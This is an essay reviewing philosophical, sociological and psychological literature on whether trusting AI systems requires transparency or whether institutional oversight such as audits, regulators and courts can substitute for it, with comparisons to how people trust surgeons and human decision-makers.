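# Whether trusting AI systems requires transparency, or whether institutional oversight can take its place

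## What do trust, transparency and oversight mean when applied to AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score loan applicants, read medical scans, drive cars and answer questions on nearly any subject. The people who depend on these systems usually cannot tell how they produce their outputs, and often neither can the companies that built them. One remedy is transparency, which means letting people see how a system works, or at least the reasons for its outputs. Another is institutional oversight, which means checks and sanctions by bodies other than the user, such as regulators, auditors and courts. Few patients can follow a surgeon's reasoning, so they rely on licensing boards and malpractice courts instead. Supporters of institutional oversight argue that people could come to trust AI in the same way.

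Whether institutional oversight can take the place of transparency depends a good deal on what the words mean, and the literature on AI uses them loosely. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discussed trust. Of these, 108 discussed it in connection with transparency and explainability, and only 23 in connection with accountability, meaning that someone has to answer for their conduct to a party who can impose consequences. Many of the papers assumed that explaining a system builds trust in it, and many used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

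### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The kind of trust that matters for most of the debate about AI is relying on someone or something without checking each act, while exposed to harm if it fails. A woman trusts her accountant in this way when she signs her tax return without redoing his sums, even though she pays the penalty if they are wrong. She would have little need to trust him if she reworked every line herself, or if a mistake would cost her nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust comes in degrees, and past a certain threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. Trust also has a scope, so the woman can trust her accountant with her taxes but not with surgery.

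Most philosophers think trust requires more than reliance. In their usage, relying on something only means planning on its happening, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Trust adds some further factor, and philosophers disagree at length about whether that is goodwill towards the person who trusts, a moral commitment, or something else. They tell trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, whereas someone whose friend gives away a secret feels betrayed.

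Suppose the accountant is careless and his client knows it, but his boss audits every return that leaves the office. The client can sensibly rely on him to get hers right. She does not trust him in the philosophers' sense, though she may well trust the firm. Oversight of AI has much the same structure. In that stricter sense of trust, oversight could at most give people good grounds for relying on a system, along with trust in whoever checks it.

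Trust is the client's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the accountant. Whether he deserves trust doesn't depend on what she thinks of him, so she can trust a dishonest accountant or distrust an excellent one. Everyone should want warranted trust, which rests on evidence of trustworthiness. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways that trust can fail to be warranted. A client may have good reasons to trust an accountant who doesn't deserve it, such as glowing references that turn out to be forged. Or she may choose a good accountant at random, in which case she had no reason to trust him and was lucky.

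In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2020) propose that trust is warranted if changing how trustworthy something is would change how far people trust it. If a client trusts an accountant because of his handsome office, that trust would survive his forgetting all his tax law, so it is unwarranted even if he happens to be good. A polished interface can have the same effect in AI, and they cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Researchers can run this test by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model worse, and measuring again. Any part of their trust that doesn't change was based on something other than the model's trustworthiness.

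### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

If an AI program prepares the return instead of the accountant, Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020), the client can rely on the program but cannot trust it. He breaks trust between people into five components, and the program can satisfy three of them, since she may have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. It fails on the other two. It cannot betray her, and it lacks the right kind of motive because it feels no goodwill towards her and cannot bear responsibility for what it owes her. Hatherley reached the same conclusion about medicine in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*.

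Ryan criticises the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which in its 2019 guidelines called for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Baltes and colleagues report that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. Ryan thinks calling machines trustworthy is a mistake that does practical harm, because it draws responsibility away from the people who make and deploy them. He does not object to trusting those people. In his example, eBay users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company.

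Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reply that a test of goodwill is too human-centred to settle the matter. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an artefact gets its obligations from its function, much as a heart is supposed to pump blood. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system that cannot recognise the simplest, most common tumours. Even if it works exactly as its designers planned, it falls short of what such a system is supposed to do. The example shows that people can ask more of a machine than conformity to its design, but Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, are not convinced that machines have obligations. For them, trusting something is one way of treating it as a person. They leave open whether an AI system could ever be a person, but insist that a developer who argues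 that a system is safe because it is a mere tool should, to be consistent, defend its reliability without appealing to trust.

A thinner notion of trust avoids much of this. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on clinicians' use of AI, takes up a proposal by Ferrario and colleagues that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it with less monitoring and control of what makes it reliable. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a panel of international experts similarly defined trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task. The tax client does this when she signs the return unread, and she owes the penalty whether or not it makes sense for her to feel betrayed. The thinner notion is therefore enough for asking what such trust should rest on. Ryan's point about responsibility still holds under this definition, because a program has no licence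 to lose and any sanction has to fall on a person or a company.

### Opacity and three kinds of transparency

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Some opacity exists because companies keep their models as trade secrets. The rest comes from how modern AI works and would remain even if companies published their models.

An old-fashioned lending program followed rules written by people, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, instead calculates a score using numbers called weights, which are arranged in layers. The application enters as a string of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output on, until the last layer produces the score. A training procedure, rather than a person,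 sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

Large networks have billions of weights, and a single weight means almost nothing on its own. A concept like "unsteady income" may be spread over thousands of weights that also help detect other patterns. Engineers can print every number and repeat any calculation exactly, yet still be unable to explain, in terms a person could check, why one applicant scored lower than another. Research that tries to close this gap is called interpretability.

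People who call for "transparency" may be asking for any of three things. Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan application.

- *Model transparency* means that someone can see and understand how the model produces its outputs, for this applicant and for others.
- A *post hoc explanation* is an account of the one refusal, produced after the fact: the applicant's debts were too high for her income, say. Often it comes from a simpler stand-in that imitates the model. Its worth depends on its faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what actually produced the refusal.
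- *Disclosure* is the developer's publication of facts about its data, tests, incidents and practices, such as how often the model misjudges applicants of different ages.

Disclosing a model is different from making it understandable. A developer can disclose a great deal about a model that nobody understands, and a bank can keep secret a model simple enough to fit on one page. Duenser and Douglas observe that an explanation still requires the user to trust the developer that it represents the system accurately, whereas full transparency shows how the system actually operates. Full transparency therefore mostly removes the need for trust, because the user can check the system herself, like a client who redoes her accountant's sums. This fits a little awkwardly with the slogan that transparency builds trust.

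Some European legal scholars argue that EU law has shifted the meaning of "transparency" from visibility to communication. Under the older meaning, citizens can ask for the minutes or the dataset and read them directly, whereas under the newer one, whoever holds the information describes it and so controls what the description leaves out. Their main example is a draft of the EU's AI Act, which required "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. On their reading, a provider could comply by supplying instructions for use and some performance statistics while revealing little about how the system works. They conceded that the draft also contained deeper duties of disclosure, written in the language of product safety.

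Defenders of the shift usually argue that raw disclosure is no use to ordinary people. The scholars reply that journalists, academics and regulators can interpret the disclosures and raise the alarm on the public's behalf. This seems right for training data and test records, but it is less persuasive for model weights, which experts can't interpret either.

### Evidence from inside and from outside

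Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI system intrinsic when the evidence for it is the system's observable reasoning, and extrinsic when the evidence is the system's behaviour. They compare this to a patient who trusts one doctor because she cites respectable studies for her recommendation, and another because he has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school known for rigorous examinations.

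Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the model actually reasons, and that this reasoning match her prior idea of good reasoning on the task. A layperson can read every step of a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) that diagnoses a rare disease, but she gains little from it because she doesn't know which questions it should contain. This kind of transparency is most useful to people who already know the subject.

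Extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation, such as a set of test cases with known answers, a record of performance in real use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. Any of these can mislead. Test cases may not resemble later cases, and the world may change after the test. The evaluation may also measure the wrong thing. For example, a bank that tests only a model's overall accuracy doesn't learn whether it treats two groups of applicants alike. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence can ever be enough to trust a system that nobody can explain. Baron thinks it can, given a sound inductive basis, while Fan thinks opacity rules it out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

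Institutions can supply expert opinion, which blurs the line between evidence from inside a system and evidence from outside it. An examiner might open the model, study its reasoning and approve it. Her judgement then rests on evidence from inside, but everyone who relies on it has only evidence from outside. They face the old question of whether to trust another person. The same system can therefore be transparent to the examiner but not to the people who rely on her verdict.

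### Transparent to whom?

Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, sort those who trust AI into users, subjects and controllers. For the loan, the user is the officer who reads the score. The subject is the applicant, who did not choose the system and cannot opt out of it. The controllers include the developer, the bank that bought the model, and the assessors and regulators who check it. The three groups face different risks. The officer risks lending to a borrower who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserved, and a banking supervisor runs neither risk.

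So the question whether trust in AI requires transparency is really three questions.

Making the system transparent to the public would let any journalist or academic look for faults that nobody in authority was looking for, and let citizens argue about whether banks should lend in this way at all. This form of transparency also conflicts most directly with trade secrets.

Transparency for the person affected is mainly about the decision. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, whether the bank had her income wrong and what she could do about it, and she has little use for the model's weights. Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, depends on some of this information. Whether she is owed reasons even when the system is well supervised is a separate question, which concerns what she is due more than how well the model works.

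A supervisor can examine a bank's model in confidence, with specialist staff and legal powers that no applicant has. The argument for relying on institutional oversight requires at most that the model be transparent to the overseer in this way, provided that the overseer is competent, honest and checking for the right things. Knowles and colleagues warn that the formal criteria controllers apply, such as those for fairness, may not match the criteria of the people affected. A supervisor could pass the model on a statistical measure that rejected applicants would not recognise as fairness.

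## How do institutions let us trust people whose reasoning we cannot see?

People rely on strangers all the time without knowing what goes on in their heads. The argument that they could rely on AI in the same way has four steps:

1. People cannot inspect the minds of the strangers they depend on.
2. They trust those strangers anyway, where institutions select them, monitor them, punish their misconduct and compensate their victims.
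3. Societies could place AI systems, and the companies behind them, under institutions of the same kind.
4. So the public need not understand AI in order to trust it.

The argument requires only that a patient cannot see her surgeon's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on whether human minds are as opaque as neural networks, which philosophers dispute. The more interesting claim is that institutions make up for what the patient cannot see, which sociologists were studying long before modern AI.

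### What stands behind a surgeon

Suppose a patient meets her surgeon once, for fifteen minutes, before he removes her gallbladder. She can't judge his technique, she will be unconscious while he works, and the operation can't be undone. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, calls her trust in him impersonal trust, which arises when people hand power to strangers they can't instruct, observe, evaluate or restrain.

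Shapiro writes that people who depend on others normally protect themselves by avoiding the dependence, spreading the risk, dealing only with people they know, or writing a contract. None of these helps much if a patient needs her gallstones removed. Avoiding surgeons would leave her untreated, she can't spread one operation over several of them, and she probably has no surgeon in the family. Writing a contract that tells the surgeon how to operate would take the same knowledge of surgery that she went to him for.

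Other bodies, which Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, therefore do for her roughly what she would do herself if she could. For a surgeon, they include the following.

- Medical schools and hospital training programmes teach him the work and watch him do it for years, which gives them time to turn away people who are bad at it.
- A licensing board keeps out anyone without the qualifications, and can later take his licence away.
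- Professional codes and hospital rules set out the procedures he must follow, and require him to put the patient's interests before his own.
- The hospital's morbidity and mortality committee reviews deaths and complications.
- Public insurers such as Medicare can refuse to deal with him, and prosecutors can charge him in the worst cases.
- Courts can order compensation if he is negligent, and his malpractice insurer makes sure there is money to pay it.

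Compensation differs from the other safeguards because paying a patient after a botched operation does nothing to make the surgeon competent. Shapiro reports that some people think insurance makes professionals careless, while others think it makes them careful, because an insurer with money at stake inspects records, sets standards and can charge more after a claim.

These safeguards also guarantee less than patients might assume. Good judgement is hard to specify in advance, so the guardians mostly check that the surgeon holds real credentials and followed the basic procedures. Shapiro notes that a professional can meet this standard and still make bad decisions or perform unnecessary surgery.

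The patient sees almost none of this oversight and none of the surgeon's reasoning. But the surgeon's colleagues on the review committee can ask him why he cut where he did, and they know enough surgery to tell a good answer from a bad one. So the surgeon is not an example of trust in something that nobody understands, because his overseers can follow at least part of his reasoning.

### Faith in systems

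Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, argues that modern life depends on trust in "expert systems", meaning bodies of technical and professional knowledge, not the computer programs of the same name. He climbs the stairs at home without fear, although he knows little about how architects and builders keep a house standing. He also drives on roads he couldn't design and boards aircraft he couldn't repair. He trusts the knowledge that an architect applies more than he trusts the particular architect.

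Giddens calls this trust faith because a layperson can never thoroughly check the experts' knowledge. But people have some grounds for this faith. They have found that expert systems usually work, and they know that regulators license machines and monitor aircraft manufacturers. Giddens treats oversight as one of several supports for trust, and he doesn't think any of them removes the need for trust.

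Most people meet these systems only through their representatives, at what Giddens calls access points, such as the fifteen minutes with the surgeon. The patient can learn little about his surgical skill from his manner, but it may be all she has to go on, and it can strengthen or weaken her faith in the hospital. Giddens calls trust between people who meet in person a "facework" commitment, and trust in the system behind them a "faceless" one.

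Giddens also observes that nobody can opt out of modern expert systems entirely, whereas a medieval villager could ignore the local priest or sorcerer. This complicates the second step of the argument, because if people have no alternative to hospitals, their continued use of them is poor evidence of trust. Some of what looks like trust may be resignation. Shapiro thinks it "far too simple" to say that people in complex societies have no choice but to trust, since they vary a great deal in how often they do so and on what conditions. But the worry is serious for AI, because a loan applicant has even less say over a bank's model than a patient has over her surgeon.

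### Who guards the guardians?

The patient can't evaluate the licensing board any better than she can evaluate the surgeon. Its members are also strangers with expertise, discretion and interests of their own, and they can be lazy, incompetent or corrupt. Shapiro argues that guarding these guardians itself depends on trust. A society can appoint someone to watch the board, but then it has to trust the watchers.

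The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a similar view in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. In an extract published by the University of Cambridge, she says the question has no complete answer, because every measure for making people keep their word ultimately rests on trusting somebody. She adds that people wouldn't need trust if they had proof.

This regress applies to surgeons as much as to AI, and people seem to manage well enough with surgeons, so it does not refute the argument from institutions. But it does limit the argument, because oversight moves trust from the surgeon to the board. That is an improvement only if the board is easier to judge, has less reason to cheat, or has more people watching it.

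Adding layers of oversight also has drawbacks. Shapiro points out that when guardians raise the penalties for failure, professionals protect themselves with unnecessary tests and treatments. Rules that keep insiders out of supervisory jobs reduce conflicts of interest, but they also exclude people who know the business. Patients go to a surgeon for his discretion, and every restriction that makes that discretion harder to abuse also makes it less useful. She compares this to the tradeoff between two kinds of statistical error, in which a stricter test lets through fewer bad cases but blocks more good ones.

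Having more guardians does not always make a person safer, either. Overlapping checks provide backup if each guardian examines the evidence independently, but Shapiro warns that if guardians rely on one another, one failure can set off a chain of others.

### The public as subjects of AI

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) apply this sociology to AI. They criticize research on trust in AI for nearly always imagining a user who knowingly chooses a system and decides whether to rely on it. Most members of the public are instead subjects of AI, like the loan applicant, and often don't know that AI was involved. Because they didn't choose the model, they can't boycott it, so their distrust puts little pressure on companies.

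Knowles and Richards apply a model of trust that Toreini and colleagues had proposed the year before. In it, a person forms a belief about how trustworthy a system is, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. The public gets stuck at every stage. Forming the belief requires expertise and the time to keep monitoring a growing number of systems. Deciding requires some understanding of the risks. Acting requires a real choice between accepting the system and refusing it, which the loan applicant doesn't have.

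They conclude that the public can trust AI only as a whole, or "AI-as-an-institution", by which they mean the rules that govern AI and the people with the power to enforce them, not the companies that make it. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares this to food, aviation and medicines. People seldom worry about these because they believe that some system regulates them and punishes breaches of safety rules.

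According to Knowles and Richards, such an institution has three dimensions, which they take from Giddens's earlier work.

- *Signification* is the shared language of symbols that tells people what they are looking at. A white coat in a hospital means a doctor. AI would need an agreed meaning for claims such as "this system is fair", and agreed evidence for them.
- *Legitimation* is the set of norms and values that members of the institution have to live up to. Companies and governments have published plenty of principles for AI, but the principles rarely specify what compliance would look like.
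- *Domination* is the power to make people comply. In AI this would mean enforceable laws, and auditors with the skill and authority to apply them.

People trust the institution when the three seem to fit together, and any of them can fail. If nobody punishes companies that violate a norm, the norm loses its legitimacy. If "fair" can mean six different things, people learn very little from a fairness certificate. Knowles and Richards thought in 2021 that all three were badly underdeveloped for AI, and blamed public distrust on this rather than on ignorance of how AI works. Their diagnosis is plausible, but they derived it from theory and did not test it on the public.

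In their account, people have to see the rules being enforced. They want regulators and companies to announce when they find and withdraw a harmful system, explain what auditors look for, and issue certificates only after a rigorous examination. Hiding failures does damage, as do companies that certify themselves and salespeople who promise that AI will soon do everything. Following the sociologist Frens Kroeger, they call all such behaviour, good or bad, "facework", because it is how an institution's representatives show outsiders whether its rules have any effect.

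For oversight to be more than a display, auditors need something to examine. Laws on discrimination, product safety and consumer protection already cover most of what people fear from AI, but Knowles and Richards argue that regulators struggle to enforce them because violations are hard to prove. They would have developers document each system for outside auditors, perhaps by adapting FactSheets, a format Richards helped create at IBM for recording how developers built and tested a system. They also propose something like case law, in which auditors would publish decisions on particular systems and later auditors could cite them, so that similar systems got similar verdicts.

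### Why telling the public more may not help

Knowles and Richards consider public explanations unnecessary and also list them as bad facework. They argue that when a bank explains to customers how its model works, it implies that they need to know, either to judge the model themselves or to challenge its decisions. An airline that handed out maintenance logs at the gate would have a similar effect, because passengers would wonder why they were being asked to judge the plane's safety.

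This argument is clever but probably too broad. If a bank tells a refused applicant which income figure it used, she can notice if the figure is wrong without auditing the model, and no auditor is likely to do that for her. Knowles and Richards do want the public to be able to scrutinise and challenge AI, and they see lawsuits as a way of developing its norms. They think documentation serves this purpose better than a simplified account of how the model works, because it can record who judged the system good enough to use, and why. Their objection is therefore strongest against explanations of the model in general, and much weaker against reasons for a single decision.

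O'Neill's lectures raise a broader doubt about the value of publishing information at all. In *Trust and Transparency*, she says that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception, and she would rather reduce lying than secrecy. Someone who wants to mislead the public can do so as easily in a published report as in a private one, and readers who face more claims and counterclaims still have to work out which to believe.

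If a bank publishes two hundred pages of test results for its lending model, that alone gives a loan applicant no more reason to trust the model, because she can't tell whether the tests were well designed or whether the bank left out embarrassing results. An inspector who can rerun the tests and fine the bank for false figures would help her more, even if she never read the results. O'Neill's point is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but disclosure is still worthwhile because journalists and academics can use what the bank publishes.

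### Someone still has to understand the system

Knowles and Richards concede that an AI system should have no part in making decisions if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches them. Regulation depends on documenting a system so that an auditor can interpret it.

How much of a concession this is depends on what the auditor must be able to interpret, which Knowles and Richards don't make clear. It could be the model's reasoning, which would rule out most large neural networks from lending and medicine. Or it could be only the facts that a FactSheet records, such as what data the developers used, which tests they ran and what they built the system for. An auditor can understand all of those facts and still have no idea why the model refused a particular applicant.

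In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) starts from the opposite claim, that trust requires transparency. He argues that to trust someone, we need good reason to believe that they are competent and that they will act on our behalf. He imagines an investor who cares about climate change and whose broker knowingly earns her a good return by investing in coal plants. The broker was competent, but she still has grounds to feel betrayed because it mattered how he made the money. To trust anyone in this sense, she needs some insight into how and why they act, which a neural network doesn't provide.

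Von Eschenbach's main example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on the medical records of 700,000 patients. It predicted future illnesses, including diabetes and schizophrenia, better than simpler algorithms did, but the researchers could not explain how it made its predictions. Von Eschenbach would call it reliable, but he would not call it trustworthy.

He asks for only limited transparency, however. A patient needs to see that a particular decision was competent and in her interest, but she doesn't need to learn the pathology of her disease, and a scan of the broker's brain would be no use to the investor. Most people can't get even this limited transparency from an AI system, because the simplified models researchers build to explain neural networks are themselves hard to read. So he considers the whole "socio-technical system", the machine together with the people and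 organisations around it. The patient trusts her doctor, the doctor trusts a technician, and the technician "presumably" understands the software's explanations.

Von Eschenbach's position is thus quite close to that of Knowles and Richards. Both accept that a system may stay opaque to the patient if the chain of trust leads to someone who can interpret it. But von Eschenbach only presumes that this person exists, and in the case of Deep Patient there was no such person. He allows that experts can also vet a system by testing it and pooling their experience, but he thinks their approval gives other people a reason to trust the experts more than the system. This distinction makes less difference on the thinner notion of trust, as reliance without checking each act, because the patient depends on the prediction either way.

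*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes a three-stage way to trust AI systems even when no one fully understands their reasoning, called LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity and eXplainability"). Developers first remove the opacity that comes from careless design, such as missing documentation or rejection letters that give no reason. They then contain the opacity inherent in the model by giving experts approximate explanations and restricting what the model may be used for. For whatever opacity remains, trust rests on institutions, through outside audits, appeals and people with the authority to overrule the machine. If those institutions find a problem, they send the system back to an earlier stage. At every stage, developers and auditors receive technical diagnostics, while the person affected gets a plain reason and a way to appeal.

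Herrera and Calderón imagine a group of banks whose lending model is largely inscrutable even to its developers. Software meant to explain the model's decisions gives very different explanations for similar applicants. Marginalised applicants do worse, and nobody can trace this to any single variable. On the strict reading of Knowles and Richards's condition, the banks would have to stop using the model. Under LoBOX they may keep it if they publish the gaps in approval rates between groups, submit to audits that use invented applicants, and have the model recertified before they change it. Applicants can take their case to an ombudsperson. If auditors keep finding unfairness, the regulator can demand that the banks retrain or redesign the model.

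The most important disagreement among people who favour institutional oversight is whether the overseer must understand the model. For Knowles and Richards, on the strict reading, the overseer stands in for the public by understanding what the public can't. For Herrera and Calderón, the overseer may understand the model no better than anyone else, and does its job by measuring results and imposing consequences. But their surgeon example supports the first view better, since the doctors who review his work can follow his reasons. So does their example of a hospital model that gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease. An analysis of the model's inputs suggests that it learned from younger patients with similar test results, who often recovered without treatment. A doctor sees the mistake and overrules the model, which she can do because she knows what a sensible reason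 would look like.

Both examples are invented, and Herrera and Calderón describe LoBOX as a conceptual proposal that nobody has yet put fully into practice. They also admit that it depends on how much people already trust institutions, and that this trust may be limited in many parts of the Global South. LoBOX can extend people's existing trust in a regulator to an AI system, so it can do little where people distrust the regulator.

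### Is the trust deserved, or does it only arise?

The second step of the argument is only that people trust surgeons when institutions oversee them. It leaves open whether the surgeons deserve that trust, so the argument could be sound even if the institutions were useless and the public had been fooled. Showing that trust in AI would be warranted requires two further claims. The first is that the institutions make the people and systems they oversee more trustworthy. The second is that if they stopped doing so, someone would probably notice and trust would fall.

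Knowles and Richards mostly explain how trust arises. In their model, people trust an institution when they perceive its rules, symbols and powers to be working together, and institutions can manage how they are perceived. A regulator could appear to enforce its rules well by publicly punishing a few small companies while leaving the largest alone. Shapiro reports that critics make this charge against professional self-regulation, saying it catches weak and marginal offenders but overlooks bad practices that are standard in the profession. She adds that some swindlers deliberately seek out licences and certificates because these attract customers.

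Knowles and Richards answer that seeking to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That seems true where the public, or somebody acting for it, can tell real oversight from a performance. Where nobody can, an organisation can gain trust more easily by faking oversight. Knowles and Richards also warn that measures meant to make AI trustworthy may not increase trust at all, in a later briefing for the Association for Computing Machinery that Lancaster University's *Trust and trustworthiness are essential for AI systems* summarises. They say researchers need to test whether such measures do increase trust.

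It is also uncertain whether institutions improve the people they oversee. Shapiro left open whether restrictions on entry make professionals more trustworthy. She wondered why her society placed so many restrictions on doctors and lawyers and so few on child-care workers. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that oversight goes wherever trust is most at risk.

Trust in aviation has better support than this, because its failures are conspicuous. Passengers know that planes nearly always land safely, and if inspectors stopped doing their job, crashes would eventually reveal it. Deaths in surgery are less public, but hospitals record them. Some failures of AI are also easy to see, such as collisions involving driverless cars. Errors in lending are harder to notice. An applicant who is refused a loan she would have repaid can't prove it, so the refusal doesn't look like an error to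 anyone, including her. Knowles and Richards themselves point out that discrimination by AI is hard to detect, and that its victims are therefore less likely to go to court. A regulator of lending models could fail for years without losing the public's trust. The comparison with surgeons and pilots is weakest where the harm stays hidden unless someone examines the records or the model.

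## Are people as opaque as AI systems, and does it matter if they are?

A surgeon's colleagues can ask him for his reasons, whereas nobody can get a comparable answer from a neural network. This difference matters only if the surgeon's answer is true, and psychologists have found that people sometimes sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. If professionals often do this, societies already rely on people whose real reasoning even their overseers cannot see. That would make it harder to insist that somebody must understand an AI system before the public can rely on it.

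### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI hold machines to a standard that people couldn't meet. They criticize a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human experts can't fully explain their decisions either, and that such a rule could keep the new systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

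Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion before attacking it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues' own position is slightly milder. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and object mainly when people expect the explanation to reveal the system's inner workings.

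They defend the first premise with evidence about hidden influences on human judgement. They quote a researcher who says human lending decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant, so a well-dressed young person does better than an unshaven one. They also cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, although nearly all of them try hard to be impartial. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent. Even if she can tell the court how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, she can't explain how her brain arrived at those weights.

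Most of this evidence shows that people are biased, and only some of it shows that they misreport the causes of their choices. Buckner, a philosopher who makes a similar argument, uses a more direct example, which psychologists call choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give each person the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made.

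The second premise rests on what people normally accept as an explanation. Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour: by physics and chemistry, by how the parts of a thing work together, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a description of her neurons wouldn't help them. Judges and officials explain themselves in the same terms. Zerilli and colleagues think companies can already offer something similar for AI. An insurer might tell a driver that her night-time trips counted against her, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

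### How well do people know their own reasons?

Choice blindness shows that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but it doesn't show how often they are. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or plot. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. Participants' correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 specialists in decision-making guessed 0.44 on average.

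Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and earned bonuses for accuracy, were worse than that person at working out the person's weights. This suggests people have some access to their own thinking and don't only infer it from their behaviour. The participants who made the choices were less good at describing how they had turned the weights into a choice, such as by considering only one attribute. Between 35% and 47% got this fully right, compared with about 17% by chance.

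These results suggest that people understand their own decisions better than Zerilli and colleagues might expect, but the task made this easier. The participants had a list of attributes in front of them, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A loan officer who dislikes unshaven applicants has no such list, and if he had one, it wouldn't include facial hair. People may report the factors they consciously weigh quite well and still miss the influences that most worry a regulator.

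AI systems may also know more about their own decisions than people in the debate assumed. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI language models from 2024 to make choices for 100 imaginary shoppers, such as one looking for a flat. Each shopper's preferences were random, and the models learned them only from examples of choices. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they actually used. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. Before any of this training, the correlations were close to zero, so the trained models could not have got their answers from common sense.

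The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the shoppers. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspect. The models may simply have learned the matching descriptions along with the preferences. Still, the gap between people and machines doesn't look large on this narrow task. That gives the first premise some support, mostly because the machines turned out to be less opaque than expected, rather than because people turned out to be more opaque.

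### Why people seem easier to understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that critics overestimate how transparent people are. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested a similar idea in three experiments with about 400 online workers each. Some participants read about a judge who estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, a recruiter who assesses video interviews, or a radiologist who diagnoses arthritis from scans. Others read about an algorithm that does the same job. Everyone rated how well they understood how the decision-maker worked, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). Half rated their understanding straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they couldn't.

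| Task | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Reading medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

At first, people thought they understood the human much better, by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Trying to explain the process lowered their confidence in both cases, but more for the human, which shrank the gap to between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant in all three experiments, but small by the usual standards (partial eta squared of 0.02 to 0.03, meaning it accounted for 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings that other effects left unexplained).

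Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that another person makes it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend. After trying to explain the process, these participants lowered their ratings by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Among participants told that the task was very difficult, the drop was no larger for the judge than for the algorithm. In another experiment, the illusion was larger for a radiologist than for an algorithm by 0.42 standard deviations, but this gap disappeared when participants first wrote about how they differed from the decision-maker.

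So laypeople may worry too little about human judges, and some of the public demand for explainable AI may come from an overly favorable view of human judgment. But the experiments measured how well people felt they understood a judge, not how opaque judges are. The results also tell us little about overseers, since a radiologist who reviews a colleague's diagnosis has training that the participants lacked.

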